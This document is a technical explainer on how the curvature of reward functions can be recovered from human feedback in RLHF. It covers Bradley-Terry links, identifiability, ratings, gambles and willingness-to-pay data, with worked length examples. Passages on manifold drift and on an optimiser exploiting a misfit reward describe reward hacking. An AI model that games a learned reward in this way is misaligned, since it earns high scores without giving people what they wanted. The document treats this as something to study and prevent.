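# Recovering the curvature of a reward function from human feedback: methods and sample requirements

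## What the curvature of a reward function is and how preference data are modelled

A reward function gives each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training a language model to do what people want, developers show people pairs of answers, record which one each person picks, and fit a reward function (the reward model) to the picks. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the method up to deep neural networks by having people compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games.

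The curvature of a reward function is how its slope changes as the outcome changes. It includes where more of a quality stops helping, how sharply reward falls away from its best point, and which qualities make one another more or less valuable. No standard method for recovering it from human feedback goes by that name. The relevant work is in reward learning, the statistics of paired comparisons, metric learning (which infers distances from people's judgements), comparison-based optimisation and utility theory in economics. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert traces the method to philosophy, economics, optimal control and reinforcement learning, and notes that "preference" has different meanings in these fields.

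### Slope, bend and trade-off

Suppose that people judge answers to some question by length alone. Let $x$ be the length in hundreds of words, and let

$$r(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(x-4)^2 .$$

An answer of 400 words has reward 0, the maximum. Answers of 300 and 500 words have reward −0.5, and one of 200 words has −2. The first derivative is the slope, $4-x$, where $x$ is the length in hundreds of words. The slope is 2 at 200 words, 0 at 400 words and −1 at 500 words. The second derivative is −1 everywhere, so each extra hundred words lowers the slope by 1. This reward, which will be the running example, therefore has curvature of size 1.

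Real outcomes differ in many respects at once, and the feature space is the set of coordinates used to describe them, such as measured attributes or a model's embedding (the list of numbers by which a neural network represents a text). With $d$ features, the slope becomes the gradient $\nabla r$, the vector of first derivatives, and the bend becomes the Hessian $H$, the $d \times d$ matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial^2 r / \partial x_i \partial x_j$. A negative diagonal entry means diminishing returns to that feature, or increasing harm past the peak, while a positive one means that each further unit adds more than the last. The off-diagonal entries are the mixed derivatives. If one is positive, more of one feature raises the value of adding the other. If it is negative, more of one lowers the value of adding the other, so the two features act as substitutes.

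To see a mixed derivative at work, give the answers a second feature $y$, the number of worked examples, and let

$$r(x,y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(x-4)^2 - 2(y-1)^2 + (x-4)(y-1), \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The best answer has 400 words and one example. Because the mixed derivative is 1, the best length changes with the number of examples, rising to 500 words with two examples. The eigenvalues of $H$ are the second derivatives along the directions in which the surface bends least and most, here about −0.70 and −4.30 (own calculation). Both are negative, so the point is a peak. If one were positive and the other negative, it would be a saddle, which is a best point along one direction and a worst point along another.

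A level surface, which economists call an indifference surface, is the set of outcomes that have the same reward value. In the one-feature example, the level surface for −0.5 consists of two lengths, 300 and 500 words. With two features, it is an ellipse around the peak, and its slope at any point is the rate at which a person would trade words for examples.

### The reward manifold and its Gaussian curvature

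One can also picture $r$ as a landscape whose height above each point of the feature space is the reward at that point. This landscape is the graph of $r$, a $d$-dimensional surface in a space of $d+1$ dimensions. The phrase "reward manifold" is best taken to mean this surface (a manifold is a space that looks flat from close up).

Geometers have a standard number for how such a surface bends, its Gaussian curvature: the product of its principal curvatures, which are the eigenvalues of a matrix known as the shape operator. Neilan, Salgado and Zhang (2019), in *The Monge-Ampère equation*, work it out for the graph of a function. The shape operator is the inverse of one matrix times another. The first, $I + \nabla r \nabla r^\top$, measures lengths along the surface and has determinant $1+|\nabla r|^2$. The second, $H/\sqrt{1+|\nabla r|^2}$, measures bending. Dividing the determinants gives

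$$K = \frac{\det H}{(1+|\nabla r|^2)^{(d+2)/2}} .$$

The curvature of the graph, $K$, is a poor target for recovering preferences because it mixes the units of reward with the units of the features. In the running example, $K$ is −1 at 400 words and about −0.089 at 200 words. Multiplying $r$ by ten changes neither the ranking of answers nor any ratio of reward differences, but it changes $K$ to −10 at 400 words and about −0.0012 at 200 (own calculation). The graph is then ten times more curved at the peak and about seventy times less curved on the slope. Taking a product also loses information. With two features, Gaussian curvature is positive at both a peak and a pit, because two negatives multiply to a positive.

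Multiplying $r$ by a positive constant multiplies every eigenvalue of $H$ by that constant, so the eigenvalues' signs and ratios don't change. It is therefore sounder to aim for claims about signs and ratios, such as "this is a peak, and it is six times sharper in one direction than in the other", than for claims about absolute sizes.

### Curvature depends on the features

The sign of the curvature can change under a nonlinear change of variable. If length is measured by its logarithm, $u = \ln x$, the second derivative of the running example with respect to $u$ is $2x(2-x)$ (own calculation), which is +2 at 100 words. At that length, an analyst who works in log-length finds accelerating returns and one who works in length finds diminishing returns, and both are correct.

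The chain rule shows where the change comes from. If $A$ is the matrix of derivatives of the old features with respect to the new, the new Hessian is

$$\hat H = A^\top H A + \sum_k \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_k}\, \nabla_u^2 x_k .$$

The second term is the slope of the reward multiplied by the second derivative of $x$ with respect to $u$, and it can change the sign of the curvature. At a peak the slope is zero, so the term vanishes. At 400 words, for example, the second derivative in log-length is −16, which is the original −1 multiplied twice by 4, the rate at which $x$ changes with $u$ there. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) gives this derivation for the training losses of neural networks, but the same calculus applies to any twice-differentiable function.

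At a peak, then, changing the features affects $H$ only through a linear change of basis. This preserves the number of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues, so a peak remains a peak in any smooth features, but it can change the eigenvalues' ratios unless it stretches all features alike. In the two-feature example, counting words singly instead of in hundreds raises the ratio from about 6 to over 50,000 (own calculation). Kristiadi and colleagues restore invariance by introducing a metric $G$, a matrix that defines the distance between points, and using the eigenvalues of $G^{-1}H$ instead of those of $H$. An eigenvalue ratio still means little until someone chooses $G$, which for rewards amounts to stating how many words count as much as one worked example.

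### From differences in reward to choices

People do not report $r$. They make comparisons, judgements of which of two outcomes is better, and they do not all choose alike. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces it with a positive strength $p_i$ for each item, so that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing $p_i = e^{r_i}$ turns this into

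$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

The link function $\sigma$, here the logistic function, turns a difference in reward into a probability $p$ of being chosen. The difference equals $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, the log-odds of the choice, so reward in this model is measured in units of log-odds. In the running example, the reward for a 400-word answer is 2 units higher than for a 200-word answer, which gives odds of about 7.4 to 1 that the longer answer is chosen, or a probability of 0.88. The reward for a 400-word answer is only 0.5 units higher than for a 300-word answer, which gives a probability of 0.62. A 300-word answer and a 500-word answer are equally likely to be chosen over each other.

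Fitting infers the reward function from people's choices. Suppose that 100 people compare a 400-word answer with a 200-word one and 88 choose the longer, and that the analyst knows the peak is at 400 words but not the size of the curvature, $\kappa$. The reward is then $r(x) = -\tfrac{\kappa}{2}(x-4)^2$. The difference in reward between the two answers is $2\kappa$, and the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of these votes, is $88\ln\sigma(2\kappa) + 12\ln\sigma(-2\kappa)$. It is −43.3 at $\kappa = 0.5$, −36.7 at $\kappa = 1$ and −49.8 at $\kappa = 2$. Maximum-likelihood fitting chooses the $\kappa$ that makes it largest, which is $\kappa \approx 0.996$, where $\sigma(2\kappa) = 0.88$ (own calculation). Training a reward model uses the same method with far more comparisons and parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as logistic regression on reward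 differences.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind the logistic function. Each answer has a fixed true reward. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each of the two answers and picks the one with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. If the difference is Gaussian instead, the link function is the Gaussian cumulative distribution, which gives a model that dates back to Thurstone in 1927. With that link, the same 88 votes imply a reward difference of about 1.17 and a curvature of about 0.59 (own calculation). Most of the gap from the logistic values is a change of unit, since the standard Gaussian is narrower than the standard logistic, but it still means that curvatures from two models can't be compared without checking their link functions.

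If the spread of the biases is $b$ times the standard spread, the log-odds of preferring answer $a$ to answer $a'$ are $(r(a)-r(a'))/b$. Rater sensitivity, $\beta = 1/b$, is the factor that multiplies a true difference in reward to give the rater's log-odds. A rater with $\beta = 0$ is guessing. A rater with $\beta = 0.5$ prefers the 400-word answer to the 200-word one only 73% of the time. An analyst who assumed $\beta = 1$ for this rater would report half the true curvature, because choices depend only on the product of $\beta$ and $r$.

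The fixed true reward is probably the strongest of these assumptions. According to Lambert, it fails in practice because preferences change during and after labelling, depend on framing, and can be cyclic when the material is complex. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating the model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, which seems about right. Christiano and colleagues had already adjusted the model in 2017 by assuming that 10% of answers are random, since people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

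The original Bradley-Terry model gives every item its own free score. That works for a public leaderboard such as the one Sun and colleagues cite, which has 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in a single comparison, far too few to score it separately. Sun and colleagues present a score that is a function of features as the way to cope with sparse data and to predict scores for new answers. Curvature also requires such a function, because a list of separate scores has no derivatives. Springall used a linear function in 1973, De Soete and Winsberg used splines (smoothly joined polynomial pieces) in 1993, and present-day reward models use neural networks on embeddings.

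### Two other curvatures

The phrase "curvature of the reward model" often refers to the curvature of the training loss in the model's parameters, rather than the curvature of the reward itself. *PILAF* (2025), a paper on choosing which pairs of answers to show to raters, computes such a Hessian for the Bradley-Terry loss. In the one-parameter fit above, the loss is the negative log-likelihood and the parameter is $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 1$, a comparison of 400 with 200 words contributes about 0.42 to the loss's second derivative in $\kappa$, while a comparison of 300 with 500 words contributes zero because the two rewards are equal whatever $\kappa$ is (own calculation). The reward's second derivative in length is −1 in both cases. Loss curvature measures how precisely the data determine the parameters, so it helps in working out how many comparisons are needed, but it does not describe the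 shape of anyone's preferences. The long-running debate over whether "flat minima" make networks generalise better, which Kristiadi and colleagues take up, also concerns loss curvature.

The curvature of the reward can also be confused with the curvature of the data manifold, the thin part of the feature space that natural images or sensible answers fill. The manifold lies inside the feature space, while the graph of the reward lies above that space, and either can be curved when the other is not. For example, if the number of sentences in an answer is always proportional to its length, the answers lie along a straight line, but the reward may still have a sharp peak along that line.

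Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, study what happens when preference training pushes an image generator off this data surface. They prove that a small enough training step leaves the surface whenever it moves a sample partly at right angles to it. In their title they call such drift a root cause of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a learned reward without giving people what they wanted. The theorem gives a sufficient condition for drift and does not show that every update drifts, and their experiments cover only a toy problem and images. Drift still matters for curvature because people have compared no samples off the data surface, so any curvature a reward model has there is extrapolated.

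### Why the shape matters to an optimiser

Lambert describes a reward model as combining helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and much else into a single number, which developers then optimise hard. Suppose the raters in the running example had seen only answers of 100 to 300 words. A straight line would fit their choices fairly well, but it would assign ever higher rewards to longer answers. An optimiser that followed it to 800 words would reach a true reward of −8, and a rater would prefer the result to a 400-word answer about three times in ten thousand (own calculation). The harm would come from the missing curvature, since the slope was right for the answers the raters saw. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting fresh comparisons during training kept their agent from exploiting weaknesses of the learned reward.

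To pick the best of several finished answers, a reward model need only put them in the right order, so its curvature doesn't matter. Sun and colleagues argue that the right order is all a reward model needs, but this is less convincing for the most common kind of training, which maximises reward minus a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for straying from the original model. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is its reward, so the size of reward differences matters as well as their order. For example, if a model's answers average 600 words with a standard deviation of 100, and $\lambda = 1$, the trained model averages 500 words with curvature 1 and 440 with curvature 4, even though both rewards rank lengths identically (own calculation).

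## What each kind of feedback can reveal about the shape

The first step in measuring curvature is to choose which feedback to collect, because some kinds cannot fully determine the shape, however much feedback people provide. A property of the reward is identifiable from a kind of feedback if unlimited data of that kind would determine it under the stated model. A property is not identifiable if two reward functions differ in that property but lead to the same data.

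### Comparisons without errors

Suppose that a rater makes no mistakes and always picks the answer with the higher reward. Her choices carry ordinal information, which concerns order alone, and no cardinal information, which concerns the sizes of differences. If $g$ is any increasing function, $g(r)$ puts all outcomes in the same order as $r$ and so leads to the same choices. The chain rule gives $g'(r)\nabla r$ for the gradient of $g(r)$, and a second differentiation gives its Hessian:

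$$\hat H = g'(r)\,H + g''(r)\,\nabla r\,\nabla r^\top .$$

The factor $g'$ is positive, but $g''$ can have either sign and any size. To see how much damage it does, let $t$ be a unit vector that lies along the level surface, so that $\nabla r \cdot t = 0$, and let $n$ be the unit vector along the gradient. Then

$$t^\top \hat H t = g'\, t^\top H t, \qquad t^\top \hat H n = g'\, t^\top H n, \qquad n^\top \hat H n = g'\, n^\top H n + g''\,|\nabla r|^2 .$$

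The unknown $g''$ enters only the second derivative along the gradient. The other second derivatives and the length of the gradient are all multiplied by $g'$, so the ratio $t^\top H t/|\nabla r|$ is the same for every $g$. Apart from its sign, this ratio is the curvature of the level surface in the direction $t$. Error-free comparisons therefore identify how level surfaces bend, that is, how the rate at which a person trades one feature for another changes as she moves along the surface. With ten features, the Hessian has 55 separate entries. Wherever the slope is not zero, error-free comparisons fix 54 numbers relative to the slope and leave one undetermined (own calculation).

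Unfortunately the missing number is often the one an analyst wants most, since it describes whether further improvement in the best direction brings diminishing returns. The product $x_1x_2$ and the sum $\log x_1 + \log x_2$, for positive $x_1$ and $x_2$, show what can go wrong. The second is the logarithm of the first, so they rank all outcomes alike, but their Hessians are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} -1/x_1^2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1/x_2^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

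Under the product, neither feature has diminishing returns and each makes the other more valuable. Under the sum of logarithms, both have diminishing returns and neither affects the other's value. At the point (1, 1), the second derivative along the level surface is −1 for both functions, but along the gradient it is +1 for the product and −1 for the sum of logarithms (own calculation). Error-free comparisons therefore cannot support a claim, based on a mixed derivative, that two features reinforce each other, except at a peak.

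The situation is worse with a single feature, because the only direction is along the gradient. In the running example, $e^{r}$ gives the same ranking of lengths as $r$, but its second derivative at 200 words is $e^{-2}(-1+2^2)$, or about +0.41, while that of $r$ is −1 (own calculation). Error-free comparisons do reveal the length at which the reward peaks and which pairs of lengths on either side of the peak tie. The ties show whether an answer that is too long loses more reward than one that is too short by the same amount.

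At a peak the slope is zero, so the second term of the formula vanishes and $\hat H = g'H$. The whole Hessian is then identifiable up to a positive factor. In the two-feature example of length and worked examples, the level surfaces around the peak are ellipses about 2.5 times as long as they are wide, the square root of the eigenvalue ratio, 6.2 (own calculation). This requires $g'$ to be positive at the peak. For example, $g(r) = -r^2$ increases for negative $r$ but turns the running example into $-(x-4)^4/4$, whose second derivative at 400 words is zero. An analyst who has only error-free comparisons must assume that the top of the surface is rounded like a parabola, since a flatter top would give the same votes.

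Economists have long distinguished a utility function, their name for $r$, from its level surfaces. According to *Topological Complexity of Manifolds of Preferences* (1986), many utility functions can represent the same preference, but each preference corresponds to exactly one oriented foliation, a family of non-crossing indifference surfaces that fills the space and has a direction of improvement. The paper says this correspondence motivated one of Gerard Debreu's definitions in "Smooth Preferences" (1972), which treats the surfaces themselves as the preference and needs no utility function.

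An assumption about the form of $r$ can supply information that the preference order lacks. Suppose that $r = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$, so its mixed derivative is zero. By the formula, the mixed derivative of $g(r)$ is $g'' f_1' f_2'$, which is zero where both features matter only if $g''$ is zero. So the additive functions that fit the choices differ only in their origin and unit, and the whole Hessian is identifiable up to a positive factor. Assuming that $r$ is quadratic has the same effect (own calculation). However, the choices can't confirm the assumption, because a person whose reward is $x_1x_2$ would choose exactly as someone whose reward is $\log x_1 + \log x_2$.

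### Noisy comparisons with a known link

People make errors when they compare answers, and these errors help reveal the curvature. Under a logistic link, the log-odds of a vote equal the difference in reward, so unlimited votes on each pair fix $r$ up to a constant, which doesn't affect any derivative. In the running example, a 300-word answer beats a 200-word one in 82% of votes, and a 400-word answer beats a 300-word one in 62%. The log-odds are 1.5 and 0.5, and the drop of 1 between them is the curvature (own calculation). An error-free rater would have picked the longer answer every time, just as she would if the reward were a straight line, so her votes would not have revealed the curvature.

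Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove this observation formally in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For each kind of data, they identify every change to the reward function that would leave the data unchanged. They find that noisy comparisons of this type leave strictly less ambiguity about the reward function than noiseless ones, because the frequency of mistakes depends on the size of the difference. They stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on repeating every comparison without limit.

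Even then the Hessian comes out in units of the raters' noise, because rater sensitivity and reward affect choices only through their product.

### What stays hidden in sequential tasks and across prompts

Skalse and colleagues study sequential tasks, in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward $R$ at each step. Its return is the sum of these rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Raters compare whole runs, called trajectories, or fragments of them. If they compare every possible fragment, including single steps against empty fragments, noisy comparisons determine $R$ completely for every step that can occur. If they compare only whole trajectories from the starting states, $R$ is determined only up to potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Over a whole trajectory, these additions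 change the return by only $-\Phi$ of the starting state. If all starting states have the same $\Phi$, this change is the same for every trajectory and doesn't affect the comparisons.

This matters for curvature because $\Phi$ can have any curvature. If a program edits a draft in several steps and raters compare complete editing sessions, their votes can show how a session's value curves with its features. But the votes can't determine the second derivative of a single step's reward with respect to draft length, because a suitable $\Phi$ would cancel it (own inference). Measuring the curvature of individual steps requires showing raters fragments of sessions.

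How much noiseless comparisons of fragments reveal about the shape of $R$ depends on the task. According to Skalse and colleagues, these comparisons never determine the scale of $R$, but in some tasks they determine everything else about it. In other tasks they determine $R$ only up to an increasing transformation that keeps zero at zero, which is the most ambiguity they can leave. The first kind of task resembles the additive case above, since a return is a sum of rewards and a nonlinear transformation of the individual rewards would change the order of some sums.

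All of this presupposes that raters judge a segment by the rewards collected in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) reject that assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In their example, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and another escapes the wall with a scrape. The first has collected more reward so far, but most people would prefer the second. They propose that people respond to regret, the amount by which a segment falls short of the best possible decisions. In comparisons they collected from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in a simulated delivery game, regret predicted the choices better than summed reward did. If that holds elsewhere, an analyst who fits summed reward to such choices will partly be measuring the shape of the future reward available at the end of each segment.

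Knox and colleagues also prove that the regret model is identifiable and that the summed-reward model is not in general. However, they use a looser definition than the one here. They call a model identifiable if unlimited data lead to a reward function with the same optimal policies, so their positive result for regret doesn't guarantee that the curvature can be recovered. Two of their negative results concern quantities that affect an agent's behavior but not the Hessian. When the segments in each pair have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the comparison. If the true reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, the votes fit +1 per step equally well, and an agent trained on that reward would avoid the goal forever. When segments consist of one step, as in the best-known applications to language models, the votes also contain no information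 about the discount factor. Skalse and colleagues avoid the first problem in their result for fragments because raters compare sequences of different lengths, and they take the discount factor as given.

Raters of language models usually compare two answers to the same prompt $q$, so any term $b(q)$ in the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels. Let $q$ be the difficulty of a question and $x$ the length of the answer. Adding $b(q)$ to the reward changes $\partial^2 r/\partial q^2$ arbitrarily but leaves $\partial^2 r/\partial x^2$ and $\partial^2 r/\partial q\,\partial x$ unchanged (own calculation). Comparisons within a prompt can therefore show that harder questions call for longer answers, but not whether reward falls off faster as questions get harder.

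### Comparisons with an unknown link

The logistic link is an assumption, and the same votes imply a different curvature under a different link. But an analyst does not need to know the link if it is the same for every pair, because equal choice probabilities then mean equal differences in reward.

In the running example, suppose the analyst starts from a 100-word answer, finds the length that beats it in 73% of votes, then finds the length that beats the new one in 73% of votes, and so on. The resulting lengths are 100, 135, 176, 227 and 300 words. Each step adds the same amount of reward, but the steps grow from 35 to 73 words, so returns to length are diminishing (own calculation). The analyst doesn't need to know what difference in reward a 73% vote share corresponds to. This procedure recovers the shape of $r$ up to an origin and a unit, and therefore the whole Hessian up to a positive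 factor.

Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) is the classic treatment of this idea. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) list stochastic choice and choice under uncertainty among the ways to derive a cardinal utility from choices. They present the philosopher Patrick Suppes, whose work they reinterpret, as opposing ordinalism, the prevailing view in economics that choices support only an order.

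Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, brings the unknown link to language models. In his model all the influence of a prompt and its two answers on the vote passes through one number, the difference in reward, and an unrestricted increasing link does the rest. Econometricians call this a single-index model. The argument that it determines the reward is short. Suppose that $r$ and another function $h$, each with its own link, reproduce all the votes. A difference in $r$ must then be an increasing function $m$ of the corresponding difference in $h$. Differences add up, since the gap from $a$ to $c$ is the gap from $a$ to $b$ plus the gap from $b$ to $c$. Hence

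$$m(u+v) = m(u) + m(v),$$

which is Cauchy's functional equation, and its only increasing solutions multiply by a constant. So $r$ and $h$ differ by a positive factor and a shift that may vary with the prompt.

The argument works only if there are at least three answers and many different gaps between them, including very small ones. Otherwise the votes can't determine the size of the curvature. If people compare only answers of 200, 300 and 400 words, the votes show that the first hundred extra words are worth more than the second, so returns diminish. The true ratio of the two gains in this example is 3 to 1, but any ratio above 1 fits the votes under some link function (own calculation).

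Kallus aims to find the best policy within a fixed limit on straying from the original model, rather than to recover the reward. That policy stays the same if the reward is multiplied by a positive factor or shifted by an amount that depends only on the prompt. The size of the curvature mattered in the earlier training example because the penalty weight $\lambda$ was fixed. If the developer fixes the limit instead, curvatures of 1 and 4 lead to the same trained model (own calculation). One of his procedures takes the reward implied by each candidate policy, fits the increasing link that best explains the votes given that reward, and keeps the candidate with the highest likelihood. He warns that this can make the loss surface rough, and he offers two other procedures that avoid the fitting step or soften its effect.

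Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, use even less of the information. Their algorithm nudges a policy's parameters in a random direction, has raters compare batches of behaviour from the old and new policies, and takes a majority vote. It then moves the parameters in that direction if the new policy won and in the opposite direction if it lost. They prove that this converges to a point where the expected reward is flat in the parameters, up to an error that depends on how well raters can distinguish similar policies. The method estimates neither the link nor the reward, so it gives no curvature. It suits someone who wants to improve a policy without learning the shape of the preferences.

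These link-free methods depend on the noise being the same for all pairs. Kallus states the condition as random disturbances that are independent of the prompt and the answers. If raters read long answers less carefully, their votes on long answers drift towards 50%, the rungs of the ladder move apart at the long end, and the analyst sees diminishing returns that may not exist. *How noisy and uneven raters change the recovered shape* covers sensitivity that varies in this way. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) instead lets the error rate vary from pair to pair and requires only that people pick the better option more often than the worse one, by a margin that does not shrink to zero. Choice frequencies then carry no information about the sizes of differences, and the analyst is back to the ordinal case, where only an assumption about the form of $r$ or a different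 kind of question can supply the missing information.

### Scalar ratings

A scalar rating gives one outcome a number on a scale. If the rating is a linear function of the rater's reward, averaging many ratings recovers $r$ up to an origin and a unit, and so gives the whole Hessian up to that unit, including its entries for prompt features. But people may use the scale unevenly. If the rating is $g(r)$ with a nonlinear $g$, the transformation formula applies again, and the term $g''\,\nabla r\,\nabla r^\top$ adds curvature to the ratings that is not in the reward.

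A rater who reserves high marks for very good answers might give a mark of $10e^{r/2}$ out of ten. In the running example, she would give the following marks (own calculation).

| Length in words | True reward | Gain from the last 100 words | Mark out of ten | Gain in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4.5 | | 1.1 | |
| 200 | −2.0 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 300 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 7.8 | 4.1 |
| 400 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 2.2 |

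True returns to length diminish throughout, but in the marks the second hundred extra words appear to be worth more than the first. At 200 words the second derivative of the marks is about +1.8, while that of the true reward is negative. If $g$ is the function that converts true reward into marks, the sign flips wherever $g''/g'$ times the squared slope of the reward exceeds the size of its curvature. The distortion is therefore worst far from the peak and absent at the peak. It also does not change the curvature of the level surfaces. An analyst who doubts that raters use the scale evenly can still trust ratings for trade-offs between features and for the neighbourhood of the best answer.

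Other kinds of feedback can reveal a bend that all raters share, but more ratings from the same people cannot, because $g(r)$ is itself a valid reward function. Skalse and colleagues prove that two data sources together leave less ambiguity about the reward than either does alone, provided that neither already contains all the information in the other. Ratings with an unknown common bend and within-prompt votes with a known link meet this condition. The votes determine the reward differences among answers to one prompt, which is enough to straighten the rating scale, and the straightened scale then places answers to different prompts relative to one another (own inference). This works only if answers to different prompts overlap in reward. A later section on rater noise covers corrections for the habits of individual raters.

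Developers can fit a reward function to ratings themselves or to the differences between ratings of answers to the same prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods. It assumes that the mean rating is a function the model can learn plus an arbitrary shift that depends only on the prompt, as when raters are harsher on some topics. For a finite set of candidate functions, the error bound for fitting ratings directly includes a term for this shift that does not shrink with more data. Taking differences cancels the shift, so the bound for fitting differences has no such term. The paper also gives an example where fitting ratings directly fails and fitting differences succeeds.

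For rewards that are linear in known features, neither method is always better. This result applies to curvature because a linear reward can be curved in length if squared length is one of the features. Suppose that raters mark down the hardest questions and that answers to those questions are also the longest. A reward fitted directly to the ratings will then tend to show falling returns to length because of the raters' harshness. Using differences between answers to the same question removes that bias, but if all the answers to each question have similar lengths, their squared lengths also differ little and the estimated curvature becomes very noisy (own inference). Lee and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance that depends on the geometry of the features, and they reproduce it in experiments on toy problems and language models. The trade-off may explain some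 of the mixed practical results they cite, including the Atari experiments by Christiano and colleagues, in which neither approach consistently led to better play.

Neither method removes a bend in the scale, because the subtraction happens after the scale is bent. In the table above, the differences between neighbouring marks still rise from 2.6 to 4.1 before they fall. Some developers convert ratings into pairs of winners and losers and train with a Bradley-Terry loss. This removes the bend but also discards the sizes of the differences, so any cardinal information must come from noise in the ratings.

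### Gambles

A person who makes no errors can still reveal cardinal information if she compares gambles. In the running example, a sure 300-word answer is as good as a gamble that yields 400 words with a probability of 75% and 200 words otherwise, because both have an expected reward of −0.5. If the reward were a straight line, she would be indifferent at a probability of 50% (own calculation). The probability at which she is indifferent gives the ratio of the reward gap between 200 and 300 words to the gap between 300 and 400, and so the sign and relative size of the curvature. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that choices between gambles determine a utility function up to its origin and unit. Skalse and colleagues extend this result to sequential tasks, where such choices determine the reward up to scale, the rewards on unreachable steps, and the same potential shaping as before.

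Plain comparisons can fail to settle even simple decisions because they don't show how much better one outcome is than another. Knox and colleagues describe a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to lead to a loss of 10 or a win. Error-free comparisons of the outcomes rank the win first, safety second and the loss last whether the win is worth 9 or 11, but the risky action is better on average only if the win is worth 11.

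Whitmeyer (2024), in *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?*, finds a similar limit for people who rank sources of information by usefulness. Finitely many rankings identify which actions a person would ever take and the beliefs under which she would take each one, but no number of rankings fixes the scale of her utility. A few statements about how much more one source is worth than another do fix the scale, leaving undetermined only the payoffs that don't depend on what she does. The missing scale matters little to an analyst who cares about signs and ratios.

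Gambles have two weaknesses. If people treat a 75% chance as though it were 65%, the error looks like curvature. Chambers and colleagues also argue that, even where the theory determines utility uniquely, a sequence of utility functions can fit ever larger sets of choices and still converge to the wrong one. They prove that recovery succeeds for choices about money, where everyone agrees that more is better. Their guarantee does not cover the running example, because reward rises with length and then falls. Later methods rely instead on assumptions about smoothness or functional form.

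### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers of language models collect the wrong kind of data. They prove that no algorithm given only the winner of each comparison can choose the best feasible model for every possible set of preferences. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 units, but loses on two others by 0.2 units each for reasons such as style. If only wins are counted, that model loses by two prompts to one.

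The theorem assumes error-free comparisons, in which the recorded winner is always the better answer. A defender of Bradley-Terry would reply that real votes are noisy, and that the noise supplies a common unit across prompts. Whitfill and Slocum's most persuasive answer is that a corrected spelling mistake and a corrected medical error would both win nearly 100% of votes, so the model would assign them the same importance. The noise measures how reliably people notice a difference, which may not match how much they care about it. They also object that most datasets contain only one comparison for each pair, but this matters less for a reward model that pools pairs through shared features.

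Their alternative is to ask people how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to replace one answer with another, a standard technique in experimental economics. Five labellers did this for over 25,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, and from a dataset released by Anthropic. The labellers reported that this took 6–10% longer than picking a winner. The method divides each labeller's values by their standard deviation and fits a reward function whose differences match the stated amounts, with squared error as the loss. The paper proves that a developer with unlimited data of this kind can always find the preferred model.

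Stated amounts of money are attractive for recovering curvature because each one is a direct reading of a difference in reward, in a unit that doesn't come from the raters' mistakes. The evidence that these readings are good is mixed. In one example with a high value (6.34), the rejected answer was only a spreadsheet error message. In another with a low value (0.13), both answers were accurate and the better one was just more formal and informative. This is reassuring, though two examples can't show much. On held-out data, a model trained on the stated amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than one trained on winners alone. Part of that gap may come from a mismatch in units, since Bradley-Terry rewards are in log-odds and the test was in standardised money. The paper also reports that the values are more sharply peaked than a logistic distribution, and treats this as evidence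 against Bradley-Terry. That inference seems weak, because Bradley-Terry assumes logistic noise on a given pair but doesn't restrict how true differences vary from pair to pair.

The method also assumes that money has constant value to the labellers, and nobody in the study actually paid. If people understate large improvements, the amounts they state will be distorted in the same way as ratings on a scale. A simple check uses three answers to one prompt, with lengths of 200, 300 and 400 words. The amount for moving from 200 to 400 words should equal the sum of the amounts for moving from 200 to 300 and from 300 to 400. In the running example, these amounts are 2, 1.5 and 0.5 in units of reward (own calculation).

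### Comparing two gaps

The most direct way to learn about curvature is to ask people which of two differences in reward is larger. Maloney and Yang's difference scaling, a method from the study of perception, shows people two pairs of items and asks which pair differs more. For rewards, we could ask whether going from 200 to 300 words improves an answer more than going from 300 to 400 does. Someone who says yes has reported a negative second difference, without having to choose a number, think about probabilities or make mistakes from which we infer the size of each gap.

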